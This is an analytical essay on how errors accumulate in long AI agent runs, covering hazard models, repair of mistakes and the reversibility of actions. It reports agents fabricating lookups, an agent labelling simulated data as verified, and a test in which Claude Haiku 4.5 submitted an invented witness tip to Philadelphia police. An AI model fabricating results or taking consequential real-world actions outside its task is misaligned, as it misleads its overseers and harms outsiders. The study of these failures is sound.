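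Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why a policy that imitates an expert almost perfectly can still do badly. It is trained only on situations the expert encountered. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge. One small mistake puts the policy in a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

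The worst case is simple enough to calculate. *Error rate* here means the probability ε that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert would encounter. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal version of the argument. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy is completely lost from then on, it gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong, counting the first error itself. Adding this up over all t gives, when εT is small,

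expected number of wrong steps ≈ εT² / 2.

If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake, and every step after a mistake is also wrong, a run of 100 steps contains about 4.9 wrong steps on average. A run of 200 steps contains about 19, nearly four times as many. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The formal result bounds the copied policy's extra cost over the expert's by εT², provided no single step costs more than 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do produce this quadratic growth. They also show when the growth is only linear. Let ε instead measure the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.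 The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and doubling the length of the run only doubles the bound.

Linear growth therefore requires both a policy that copes with the consequences of its own mistakes and a world in which those consequences are limited. Training can help with the policy. For example, DAgger, an algorithm proposed by Ross and colleagues, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. But no training method can change how much of the damage from a mistake is reversible. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, u grows with the length of the run and the bound is quadratic again.

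The parallel with language models is fairly close, because they first learn by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) count text generation among the applications of imitation learning, though they also question whether behavior cloning has the quadratic disadvantage attributed to it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a model on its own runs, including the mistakes. This fits with the finding that reasoning models were immune to planted errors.

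Like the running-sum experiment, the theory concerns what happens after a mistake. In the worst case above, the hazard of a first error stays constant at ε, but the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run's length. If every wrong step does some damage, that number is a better measure of harm than the failure rate.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing the length of a task with the position within a run. Hamilton's curves compare success rates on separate sets of tasks, such as ten-minute tasks and eight-hour tasks, and the data don't record when in a run the agent failed, while the running-sum experiment follows one task from turn to turn.

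Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.1% per step on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. At the first step, the pooled hazard is the average of the two, 2.55%. After 50 steps, 95% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 8% of those on hard tasks are. More than 90% of the surviving runs are then on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard has fallen to about 0.5%. After 100 steps it is 0.13%. Someone who saw only the pooled figures might wrongly conclude that the agent improves during a run.

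The pooled hazard can fall even when the failure rate rises within every run. If both rates double over the first 50 steps, to 0.2% and 10%, the pooled hazard still drops from 2.55% to about 0.4%, because the hard runs fail and leave the pool even faster.

Demographers have used this idea since the 1970s to study mortality, and Zhao (2026) applied it to METR's curves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks differ in difficulty and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a fitted Weibull shape only sets a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1, 2 or anything higher. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, and the fitted shape came out at 0.53. A mixture of constant hazards could also have produced METR's log-logistic curve whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon,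 as it is for all six models in the earlier table of METR's horizons. So Hamilton's fits and Ord's revision are sound descriptions of how success falls as tasks get longer, but they don't show that any run becomes safer as it goes on.

Mittal's projections look like another case of mixing. The study puts mean reliability per step at 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. An agent with a reliability of 0.61 at every step would complete only 2% of 8-step tasks and almost no 100-step tasks. The projections probably average over combinations of model and task, some nearly perfect and others very unreliable, with only the nearly perfect ones contributing at 100 steps.

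Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls within a task, two successes at one hour are less likely than one at two hours, and if it rises, they are more likely. Zhao made this comparison with METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For some of the stronger models, the estimates pointed to a rising one. To guard against faults shared by runs that METR launched together, Zhao also compared only runs launched at different times. This showed a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data and three out of five in the newer data. The result is fragile, because in the newer data it vanished for all ten strong models when Zhao kept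 only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Even with repeated runs, this reading assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, the hazard will appear to rise during the run even when it doesn't.

To test this assumption, Zhao gave models chains of small calculations, in which each result feeds into the next, and compared 24-step chains with 48-step chains that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when another 48 followed.

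A longer chain requires longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and the extra input accounted for most of the difference on the first model and about half on the second. The lists for the 48-step chain added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern context window.

The hazard thus depends on the total length of the task as well as on the current step. This may also be true of realistic work. Khanal and colleagues found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They attribute the rise to errors that persist, but failures this early suggest that the long tasks were harder from the start.

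Zhao's chains also provide the clearest evidence that the hazard can rise within a run, because the model's progress is visible at every step. If the second half of a 48-step chain were no harder than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the first experiment, the actual figure was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that. This shows that the hazard rose on at least some chains, though not necessarily most, and that reasoning doesn't remove every source of decline, even if it protects against errors in the history.

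These were small open models doing arithmetic, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a leading agent doing real work. Present evidence doesn't prove that the hazard falls within a run, and it plausibly rises for at least some tasks. The pooled curve is still the right one for some purposes, such as judging a run when the user doesn't know how hard the task is. In that case, 50 steps without failure are a good sign, because hard tasks tend to fail sooner. But this doesn't mean that making the task 50 steps longer would add little risk, since the extra length may make every step harder, including the early ones.

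Splitting a long task may prevent some of this rise in errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short chain. However, this relied on already knowing that the intermediate result was correct.

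## Noticing and repairing errors during a run

An agent usually can't be sure that its intermediate results are correct. When one is wrong, the outcome depends on whether the agent repairs the mistake in time. The formula p^N ignores repair, but Wang and colleagues include repair in a three-state model. A run is *clean* if it contains no uncorrected error, *contaminated* if it contains an error but can still succeed, and *failed* if it is beyond recovery.

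### The three-state model

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run either stays contaminated, becomes clean again with probability r because the agent repairs the error, or fails for good with probability b. The table, called a transition matrix, gives the probability of moving from the state in each row to the state in each column.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
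|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the top row means a clean run can't fail in a single step, since it has to become contaminated first. The bottom row means a failed run stays failed. The middle entry, 1 − r − b, is the probability that an error persists for another step without being repaired or ending the run. The "Alex Turner" run stayed contaminated for its last 81 turns.

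Multiplying the matrix by itself N times gives the probability of each state after N steps. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with q set to 0.03 and b to 0.05. If the agent never repairs anything, a run survives 100 steps with a probability of about 0.1. If r is 0.25, that probability is about 0.6. Survival here includes runs that are still contaminated at step 100 and may be about to deliver a wrong answer. The probability of ending clean rises from about 0.05 without repair to about 0.6 with r at 0.25.

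In this model, the hazard rate is zero at the first step and rises as some runs become contaminated, even though the agent gets no worse. It levels off after about ten steps when r is 0.25, and after more than a hundred when there is no repair.

### What halving each rate achieves

A simple formula approximates the level at which the hazard settles. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chances of these at each step are r and b, so a fraction b/(r + b) of errors end in failure. If q is small compared with r + b, the run is clean nearly all the time, and new errors arrive at a rate of about q per step. Multiplying the two gives

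long-run hazard ≈ q × b / (r + b).

With the numbers above and r = 0.25, this is 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.005, or one failure per 200 steps. The exact value is slightly lower, 0.0046, because the model doesn't count new errors while a run is already contaminated.

The next table uses illustrative figures to show the effect of changing one rate at a time. The hazards come from the approximation and the survival rates from the full matrix.

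| Case | q | r | b | Long-run hazard | Survival over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3% | 0 | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Baseline | 3% | 25% | 5% | 0.50% | 64% |
| q halved | 1.5% | 25% | 5% | 0.25% | 79% |
| b halved | 3% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.27% | 79% |
| r doubled | 3% | 50% | 5% | 0.27% | 77% |
| r halved | 3% | 12.5% | 5% | 0.86% | 49% |

Halving q always halves the hazard. Halving b has the same effect on the formula as doubling r, because only their ratio matters. Either change nearly halves the hazard if the agent already repairs most of its errors. If it repairs almost none, nearly every error eventually leads to failure, and a lower b mostly delays that failure.

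The model leaves out at least two important things. A wrong payment can take a run directly from clean to failed, so the zero in the top row would have to be a positive number. That number would add to the hazard however much r improved. In the model, an old error is also as easy to repair as a new one and doesn't make further errors more likely, but planted errors did lower later accuracy in the running-sum experiment.

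### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues also examined how errors develop in practice, using 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of teams of AI agents answering research questions. For each run, a separate instance of Anthropic's AI model Claude read the full record and noted, among other things, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and whether anything in the run contradicted that fault.

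In the 88 runs from Who&When, the larger collection, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The agents usually didn't mention the evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

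An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Claude judged that in 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

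The study's most serious limit is that it contains only failed runs. If a team had acted on the evidence and succeeded, its run would not be in the sample. The annotator also looked specifically for errors that reached the final failure, so an error that the agents fully repaired could not qualify. The finding that no response removed the error is therefore close to true by definition. For the same reason, 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general, and the study can't be used to estimate r.

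The labels are uncertain too, because no human annotators repeated the labeling. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude's choice was within one step of the one human labelers had earlier marked as decisive, although Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions. Some failures were not the agents' fault. A text search of the full collection showed that in 26 of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

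The study does show that many failures were avoidable in principle, since the information needed to stop them was already in the run.

### Do capable agents simply fix their mistakes?

Agents often fail to notice or fix their mistakes, so small error rates still matter in long runs. Measuring how often agents recover requires successful runs as well as failed ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

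The 30.5% overstates recovery because it includes runs in which the mistake turned out not to matter. Recovery also varied widely between kinds of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test exposes an error the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that r depends on the environment as well as the agent.

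*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to faults with and without an explicit error message. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, while the software around them introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error message, such as a timeout notice. In other runs, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms.

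Kraishan introduced the faults regardless of whether the run later succeeded, so these rates avoid the selection problem in the study of 95 failed runs. However, the models were fairly small or old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. More reasoning didn't help them notice the faults. The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without reasoning, though they changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected made no significant difference either.

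The objection therefore holds best when feedback is visible and prompt. An agent that writes a broken function and immediately runs a good test will probably fix the function. The objection is much weaker when the error is a false belief that nothing later contradicts. In 27 of the 95 failed runs, the annotator found no contrary evidence before the failure, so the agent might not have caught the error even by reading the record more carefully. It would have had to doubt something that looked fine and check it.

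### Recovery with recent models

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested recovery on desktop tasks that often involved several applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and identified the error that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state at various points up to 25 steps after the error, and let the same agent continue from there with its own history. This produced 2,250 test cases.

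Without any hint, GPT 5.5 showed awareness of the error in 38% of its cases and went on to complete the task in 22%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 33% and 24%. The three weakest agents completed the task in less than 5% of their cases.

These numbers probably make the strong agents look worse than they are. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from scratch, so its 27 failures were presumably the hardest cases. The test covered only errors that agents had already failed to fix once, so it left out any mistakes GPT 5.5 had repaired on the way to success.

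Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. Of the 48 cases in which agents took over immediately after an error and recovered, 33 involved execution slips such as misclicks, which the next screenshot usually reveals, and none involved a planning error. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post, and nothing on the screen looked wrong.

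Older errors were also harder to repair. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of errors when it took over immediately, 19% after 15 steps and none after 25. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the one showing the original error. None of the six agents recovered at that point, but there were only 180 such cases, and most probably came from weak agents that rarely recovered anyway. If r falls as an error ages, the three-state model overestimates how often agents repair errors that survive the first few steps.

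Repairing errors also seems to be partly a separate skill from doing the task right the first time. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on more examples of successful work, its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training it on 8,577 examples of recovery raised its success rate from a clean start to 24.5% and its recovery rate to 10.3%. Even then, it never recovered from an error 20 or more steps old.

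In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower ability, returning the computer to an earlier state. They pushed successful runs off course and checked whether the agent got back to where it had been. Agents rarely did this on their own. Giving them the earlier state as an explicit target raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so they could do more than they attempted. But an agent can also repair an error by going forward, such as by correcting one wrong cell in a spreadsheet without undoing everything after it. A low rate of return to earlier states therefore doesn't imply an equally low r.

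Attempts at repair can also go wrong. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery stage to full runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, but that of EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at recovery, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. They ran the benchmark only twice for each setting, so either change could be noise.

### Finding the first mistake

An agent that knows something is wrong still has to work out what. Hu and colleagues measured how much hints about the error help. The three strongest agents they tested recovered in 18% of cases without a hint, in 24% when told that an error existed, and in 37% when also told its step, application and type.

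Models that only read the record of a run have trouble finding the error too. *AgentProcessBench* had 20 models judge every step in its 1,000 runs. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. Later steps are easier to judge, perhaps because one early mistake can lead to a series of obviously wrong steps.

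The runs in *AgentProcessBench* are short, averaging between about 3 and 16 steps depending on the task set and outcome. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on longer runs, averaging around 30 steps. The best scores were 26.8% of first mistakes found in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 65.8%, which includes credit for recognizing runs without errors. But within this longer collection, accuracy also fell as runs got longer, so length seems to be part of the difficulty.

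Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on their labeled runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models. An agent with a checker like this might learn about an error soon after making it.

But knowing where an error is often isn't enough to fix it. GPT 5.5 still failed in 58% of its cases when Hu and colleagues told it where the error was. In tasks that involved more than one application, agents went back to the application where the error began in 33% of runs without this hint and 93% with it, but only about one in ten of the runs that got there recovered. By that point the error may have spread to several files, and the agent has to find and correct every copy.

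## What makes an action irreversible

Finding every copy of a mistake only helps if the agent can then correct them. An agent can usually fix a wrong cell in a spreadsheet, but it usually can't take back a message sent to a stranger. Many actions fall between these, and whether they can be undone depends a lot on circumstances the agent may not see, such as whether anyone kept a backup.

### The definition from planning

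Classical planning, a branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, defines reversibility precisely. Planners usually describe the state of the world as a list of facts, and each action adds some facts and removes others. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) summarizes the definition this way: an action a that turns state s into state s′ is reversible in s if some sequence of later actions π turns s′ back into s.

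The definition requires only that such a sequence exist. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a report. Retyping the same characters would restore the file exactly, and that sequence of keystrokes exists even if nobody remembers the text. Taken literally, the definition makes the deletion reversible, although nobody could carry out the reversal.

It also ignores effort and time limits. Six months of work by a team of engineers counts the same as pressing "undo". Many real undo options expire, like a trash folder that empties after 30 days, but a list of facts doesn't include time unless someone adds it. Kang and colleagues sort agents' actions into five tiers, one of which is for actions that are reversible only while a stated condition holds.

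Whether an action counts as reversible depends on which facts are on the list. If the list covers files but not what people know, publishing a confidential document counts as reversible, because the agent can restore every fact on the list by taking the document down a day later, even if people have already read it.

Later planning research distinguished uniform from non-uniform reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it whatever the earlier state was. Switching on a setting is not uniformly reversible, because the agent should switch it off again only if it was off before. An agent that didn't check the setting first doesn't know whether to switch it off.

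For agents, then, a practical definition has to include the effort and expense of recovery. An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. It is *compensable* if nobody can erase it but a later action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. It is *irreversible* if nobody can do either with acceptable effort and expense. The effort includes finding out what to do and doing it before it is too late. The person who bears the damage may disagree with the person who runs the agent about what is acceptable.

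### The agent's memory and the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when users change their minds in the middle of a run. It divides the state of a run into the *epistemic state*, which is the agent's context, beliefs and collected information, and the *world state*, which is the changes the agent's actions have made outside it. An engineer can always roll back the epistemic state by deleting everything in the context after a chosen step, but can roll back the world state only partly, depending on what the agent did. Neither rollback recovers the computing time already used.

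As the "Alex Turner" run showed, rolling back an agent's memory doesn't undo the effects of its actions. It can also cause new damage. If an agent pays an invoice at step 40 and an engineer then restores the agent to step 39, it has no record of the payment and may well pay again.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's reversibility limits its flexibility. Neither a better planner nor a longer context window would let an agent recall a delivered email. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from their definitions of the action classes. The result's practical value therefore depends on whether real actions fit those classes. Their experiments don't show whether real actions fit, because the researchers simulated the tools and labeled each one with its class in advance.

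### Two sets of classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with five classes, R0 to R4. The table shows the two schemes side by side.

| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | An exact return to the earlier state | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
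| Compensable | R2, compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| (no equivalent) | R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Changing access rights |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | No known way to recover | Deleting the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" is a poor name for actions that change nothing. Programmers normally use it for actions that have the same effect whether done once or twice, such as deleting a file.

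The schemes differ most over what counts as an exact return. Zhai and colleagues require that an inverse action exist. Waghmare and Sufi also require that the earlier state was recorded in full, that the agent already has the authority to restore it without help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An agent may lack permission to restore an old value even when a log contains it, so the class depends on who is acting. For example, an administrator may be able to reverse a change that is R3 for an ordinary user.

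They also disagree about communication. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it.

### Do the classes hold up?

Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Their registry, drafted with AI assistance, puts 62% of the tools in R0, 6% in R1, 3% in R2, 7% in R3 and 21% in R4. More than half of the tools that can change something are therefore in R4, the irreversible class.

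Their program gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but they derived the expected classes from the program's own rules, so the checks show only that it follows those rules.

Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry classed as exactly restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. The review was not independent, so the 51% match does not measure accuracy. The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about whether an outsider might observe the change and who could reverse it, which usually can't be determined from a tool's name.

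In one of the recovery experiments, which used real software, an agent edited a text file, someone else then edited it, and a recovery program tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text and erased the other person's work every time. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

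Git, which records a code project's history, has a command that removes the most recent commit (a saved set of changes). The command successfully undid an ordinary commit by the agent. But after a colleague added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

An agent that creates a database table can easily reverse the action by deleting the table. But if another user has added a row in the meantime, deleting the table also destroys that row. Under the planning definition, this is still a perfect reversal, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted.

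Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it did not recover text from a richer editor in any of the three. They automated the browsers in different ways, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, whether an agent destroys someone's writing by closing a tab may depend on software the agent didn't choose.

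These small experiments show that an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible, and that the evidence gets weaker as work accumulates after the action. In a long run, that work comes from the agent as well as from other people. Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general.

### Hard cases

Deleting a file is the standard example of an action whose reversibility depends on the circumstances. Deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible in both schemes, but the same command is reversible if there is a complete, recent backup that the agent is allowed to use. The backup also has to survive the deletion, and a copy in the same folder or on the same disk may not. An agent with permission to delete both the data and the backups can destroy both, perhaps with a single command.

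A payment can fall into almost any class. If an agent working for a shop charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the extra charge, so the mistake is compensable. If the agent instead transfers money to a stranger, recovery depends on the stranger's cooperation or on a bank, which makes the transfer R3 at best. Zhai and colleagues count a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Even a full refund may leave some harm in place, such as a rent payment that bounced because of the double charge.

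An email can be compensable in one respect and irreversible in another, which probably explains why the two schemes disagree about it. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a correction sent the same day repairs nearly all the harm. But a correction does nothing for an email that contains everyone's salaries, because the information is true, the harm comes from people knowing it, and the agent can't make them forget.

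By that reasoning a password leak would be irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's rules would class it as R4, but it is compensable until someone uses the password, because changing the password makes the leaked one useless. If an intruder logs in first and copies the customer records, changing the password prevents further logins with it but doesn't undo the copying. The class of the same leak can therefore change after the agent has finished.

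An account rename can be undone by changing the name back. In the "Alex Turner" run, the agent could have done this at any point with the same administrator rights it had used to rename the account. But that would not have helped anyone who had already sent a private message to the wrong account. A rename is therefore reversible at first and becomes less so as other people rely on the new name.

The last case is a series of edits that is hard to undo even though each edit is easy to undo. In planning, a sequence of reversible actions is itself reversible because one can apply the inverses in the opposite order, but this requires knowing which actions were taken. Suppose an agent wrongly flips 100 yes-or-no settings out of 1,000 and leaves no log. Flipping a setting back takes a second, but there are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 settings out of 1,000, and nothing in the system shows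 which choice is right. Someone has to check all 1,000 settings against another source, if one exists. With a log, they would only have to flip the 100 settings back. This danger grows with the length of the run, and classifying actions one at a time can't reveal it.

### The false murder tip

Reversibility can also depend on whether anyone notices. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. The model had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one.

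Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

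Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behavior, and rates the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. That seems right for this tip, but the impact was small more because the tip was labeled spam than because of anything Anthropic or the model did. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and withdrawing the tip in October would not have given them that time back.

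Withdrawing it would have been easy throughout, and a phone call on July 19 would have done it. Nobody made the call for 72 days because nobody knew there was anything to withdraw, even though the logs contained the evidence. An easily offset action can thus do the same damage as an irreversible one if detection takes long enough.

According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but left it free to submit other forms. A tip doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so the ban on destructive submissions doesn't clearly cover it. The Model Context Protocol has a similar limitation. Developers can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems, but not as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes, the result differed from their registry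 for 118 of 481 tools.

The police website was also real. If Anthropic had given the model a copy of it, entering the same words in the same form would have affected no one outside the test.

### How often agents do things they can't take back

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic used Claude to label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

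This is far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible. The two figures are based on different tools and definitions, but a gap is unsurprising because agents use some tools much more than others. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample, and a coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times without sending anything to anyone.

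Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference in one of their results. They define a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. From this they infer that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n steps that are hard or impossible to undo. This would follow if the agent used every tool equally often. If one tool out of ten is irreversible, the formula predicts at least ten such steps in a run of 100, even if the agent uses that tool only once, to send an email at the end.

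The 0.8% is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call from its context, which may not show whether a backup or log exists. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests. The estimate also depends on how actions are classified, since Zhai and colleagues would call some of those customer emails compensable.

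For long runs, the share of runs that contain at least one irreversible action would be more useful. Anthropic couldn't calculate it because it had no reliable way to link separate calls into runs. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-call runs would contain at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower because irreversible actions are likely concentrated in certain runs. An agent that answers customers' emails may take one every few steps, while many coding agents take none.

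In the sample, which dates from late 2025 and early 2026, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of calls. Agents in these fields routinely send messages and move money, so the overall share of irreversible actions will probably rise as their use grows.

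## How irreversibility turns variability into tail risk

If an agent can undo everything it does, a failed attempt wastes little more than time, and the user can run it again. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts will then almost always succeed within five or six tries. Even a small chance of an irreversible mistake limits how much retrying can raise the overall success rate, because the user can't retry after such a mistake.

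### Why retrying stops helping

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s, fails harmlessly with probability u and fails irreversibly with probability v, so that s + u + v = 1. After a harmless failure, the user restores the starting point and tries again. The agent succeeds on the first attempt with probability s, on the second with probability us, on the third with probability u²s, and so on. Adding these up gives

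probability of eventual success = s / (1 − u) = s / (s + v).

By the same reasoning, the probability of eventual permanent loss is v / (s + v). The table gives illustrative figures for s = 0.60, u = 0.39 and v = 0.01.

| Attempts allowed | Success | Permanent loss | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.0% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
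| No limit | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% |

Retrying is still worthwhile here, since it adds 38 percentage points of success and 0.6 points of loss. But each extra attempt adds to both in the same proportion, so there is one loss for every 60 successes no matter how often the user retries. Raising the 98.4% ceiling requires lowering v relative to s.

Retrying is riskier on harder tasks. If s is 5% and v is still 1%, unlimited retrying ends in permanent loss 17% of the time. If the agent can't do the task at all, s is zero, and unlimited retrying always ends in permanent loss. Such tasks are common near the limit of an agent's abilities, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed. A user who can't tell a hard task from an impossible one therefore needs a limit on retries. Even with a limit of ten attempts, an impossible task carries a 9.6% chance of permanent loss when v is 1%.

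The formula also assumes that the user can tell the three outcomes apart. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, the attempt looks like a harmless failure, and retrying pays the bill twice.

Benchmarks often don't distinguish u from v. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. With a score of 60%, v could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and the ceiling on eventual success anywhere from 100% down to 60%.

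### Many runs that each look safe

Permanent losses also accumulate across runs. If each irreversible action has a probability q of causing a permanent loss, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss in m such actions is

1 − (1 − q)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−qm).

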